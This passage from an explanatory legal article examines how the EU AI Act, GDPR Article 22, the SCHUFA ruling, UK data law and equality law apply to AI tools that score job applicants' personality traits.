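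Small additions to a questionnaire could change how the law treats it. If a second program combines the questionnaire score with the applicant's CV to produce a ranking, the combination would count as one high-risk system under the European Commission's draft. If the software also times the applicant's keystrokes to detect stress, the ban applies, because under the 2025 guidelines it covers inferring emotions from the way someone types.

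The transcript model is an AI system that evaluates candidates, so it is high-risk. It probably escapes the emotion ban because extraversion is a lasting tendency, not an emotion, and because the Commission's 2025 guidelines don't treat written text as biometric data. The second reason is open to challenge because the clause that sets out the ban doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes that limit from other parts of the Act, and its guidelines are non-binding, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The EU's Court of Justice could therefore read the ban more broadly. If the supplier adds pitch and loudness to the model, the second reason no longer applies.

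The supplier of the video model would argue that its software does not infer emotion, because emotional stability is a trait rather than a passing emotion. It could add that, under the draft guidelines, merely detecting a smile is not emotion recognition. On that reasoning, a model that counts smiles to score extraversion might be allowed.

Facial tension is different, because it is evidence of low emotional stability only if it shows that the person is anxious or upset. The model seems to infer an emotion during the interview and then generalise from it. In its draft, the European Commission also warns suppliers not to evade the rules by calling an emotion an attitude, and it would probably object to calling one a trait too. The supplier has a stronger case if the model scores the image directly, without a separate step that labels the person anxious. The Act doesn't specify whether inferring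 a tendency to feel anxious counts as inferring an emotion.

The exceptions are unlikely to help. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the Commission reads them narrowly, so software that detects burnout or depression at work remains banned. An ambulance service would therefore struggle to justify the video model by arguing that calm staff protect patients. A supplier can avoid most of this risk by scoring only the transcript, and the 2025 benchmark suggests that doing so would barely reduce accuracy.

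### Is a trait score a social score?

The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". Trait scoring seems to fit that description, but the ban applies only if the score leads to people being treated badly, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour.

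A score from one job interview, used once to fill that job, hardly fits. The evaluation doesn't cover a period of time, and the employer uses the applicant's answers in the context in which she gave them. A company that built personality profiles from years of posts in hobby groups and sold them to employers would be at much greater risk.

A court would probably hesitate to turn the social scoring ban into a general test of whether hiring criteria are relevant, because Annex III regulates software that evaluates candidates, which implies that such software can be legal. But the word "unjustified" in the ban is open to some interpretation, and an applicant for night-time data entry might argue that rejecting her for low extraversion is unjustified because the trait has nothing to do with the job.

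### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job applicant has such an effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can make such decisions only if they are necessary for entering into a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

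Since the SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, employers can't safely assume, as many do, that Article 22 doesn't apply to them because a recruiter clicks the final button. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the bank had made the decision to refuse the loan.

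The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's step counted as the decision. The woman could not then get an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, or from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision.

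The reasoning fits a recruiter who almost always accepts a trait score. Suppose software marks 1,000 applicants "pass" or "fail" and the recruiter follows it 980 times. That alone doesn't prove that the software decided, because the recruiter might have reached the same conclusions without it. The employer could check by hiding the marks from some recruiters. If those recruiters agree with the software on only 65% of applicants, while recruiters who see the marks agree on 98%, the score is determining the outcome in about a third of cases. The judgment doesn't set a threshold for how much influence is too much.

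Responsibility may also be less clear than in the credit case. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, while a hiring supplier often processes data on the employer's instructions. The employer, rather than the supplier, would then usually have to comply with Article 22.

Under the AI Act, a recruiter's review makes no difference to whether the software is high-risk, but under the GDPR, a real review can take the decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant information. A recruiter who sees only that an applicant scored in the 31st percentile for conscientiousness can't consider all the relevant information.

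If Article 22 applies, the employer's best justification is usually necessity. The authorities accept in their guidelines that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 60 applications could have a person read them. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would allow automated decisions needed for a contract even where a person could have made them, so employers should check whether it has become law.

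Applicants also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the company has to explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data, for example by showing how different data would have changed the result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. For a video interview score, the explanation could be that the applicant's short answers lowered it.

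### Why consent rarely works

A box marked "I agree to the analysis of my personality" may not solve these problems for an employer, because consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely and can withdraw it without being disadvantaged. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers consent problematic for current and future employees because of the employer's power over them.

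Consent could be valid if the employer offered an equally good alternative, such as a live interview, and treated applicants who chose it no worse. Otherwise, employers usually rely on their legitimate interest in choosing suitable staff. They have to show that the processing is necessary for that purpose and that applicants' interests don't outweigh their own.

Employers need a further justification to process health data, and an emotional stability score might count as health data if it reveals depression or an anxiety disorder. The Court of Justice has held that information from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact may itself be sensitive. It is unclear whether an ordinary questionnaire score reveals enough to count as health data. If it does, the employer will often need explicit consent, the justification least likely to be valid in hiring.

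### The United Kingdom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. Its *AI tools in recruitment audit outcomes report* (2024) found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Some inferred people's gender and ethnicity from their names, a method too inaccurate to monitor bias properly. Others collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. Some suppliers wrongly claimed that they only processed data for employers and so weren't responsible for complying with most of the law. The ICO made nearly 300 recommendations, and the suppliers accepted all of them at least in part.

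The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that make automated hiring decisions easier to justify. Under these rules, in force since February 2026, an employer can let software reject applicants without getting their explicit consent or showing that this is necessary for a contract, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health. The employer must still tell applicants about the decision and let them comment, contest it and have a person intervene. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an employer can't avoid these safeguards by having a recruiter approve every score without thinking. British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

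In June 2025 the ICO said it would examine automated decisions in recruitment, update its guidance and prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. British law doesn't ban inferring emotions at work, so the video model that scores facial tension could be legal in the UK but illegal in the EU. But the ICO warned in 2022 that emotion analysis technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and a supplier would struggle to show that such software processes data fairly.

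### Does any rule require evidence about job performance?

None of these laws generally requires a supplier or employer to prove that a trait score predicts job performance. The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no minimum and doesn't specify what the score should be compared with. A supplier could report that its conscientiousness scores correlate 0.40 with interviewers' ratings without reporting whether they predict job performance.

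Two of the Act's less noticed requirements come closer. Suppliers must record their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". A company that trains its model on interviewers' ratings would therefore have to record its assumption that the ratings measure conscientiousness, and a regulator could ask why it assumes this. Suppliers must also test their systems with measures suited to the intended purpose. If the stated purpose is to predict who will do the job well, showing that the system agrees with interviewers is not enough. But a supplier can reduce what it has to test by stating a narrower purpose. If it says the system only estimates personality, it may never have to test whether the scores predict job performance.

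Data protection law can also indirectly require that a personality score predict job performance. An employer would struggle to argue that scoring applicants' personalities is necessary for choosing good staff if the scores don't help identify them. In its audit report, the ICO also says that better-than-random accuracy may not be enough to show that a tool treats people fairly. If applicants who score in the top half have a 53% chance of being top-half performers, the software is only slightly better than random selection, which would give 50%. Neither the GDPR nor the ICO sets a minimum figure for accuracy.

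Equality law requires the most evidence, but only after an applicant shows that a test disadvantages a protected group. In both the EU and the UK, the employer must then show that the test is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant with Asperger's syndrome asked to give short written answers instead of taking a multiple-choice test of judgement. The employer refused, and she narrowly failed. The tribunal accepted that the employer had a legitimate reason to test candidates' decision-making, but she won because the employer could have tested hers through short written answers. Evidence that a trait score predicts performance would therefore not be a complete defence if the employer could have assessed a disabled applicant fairly in another way.
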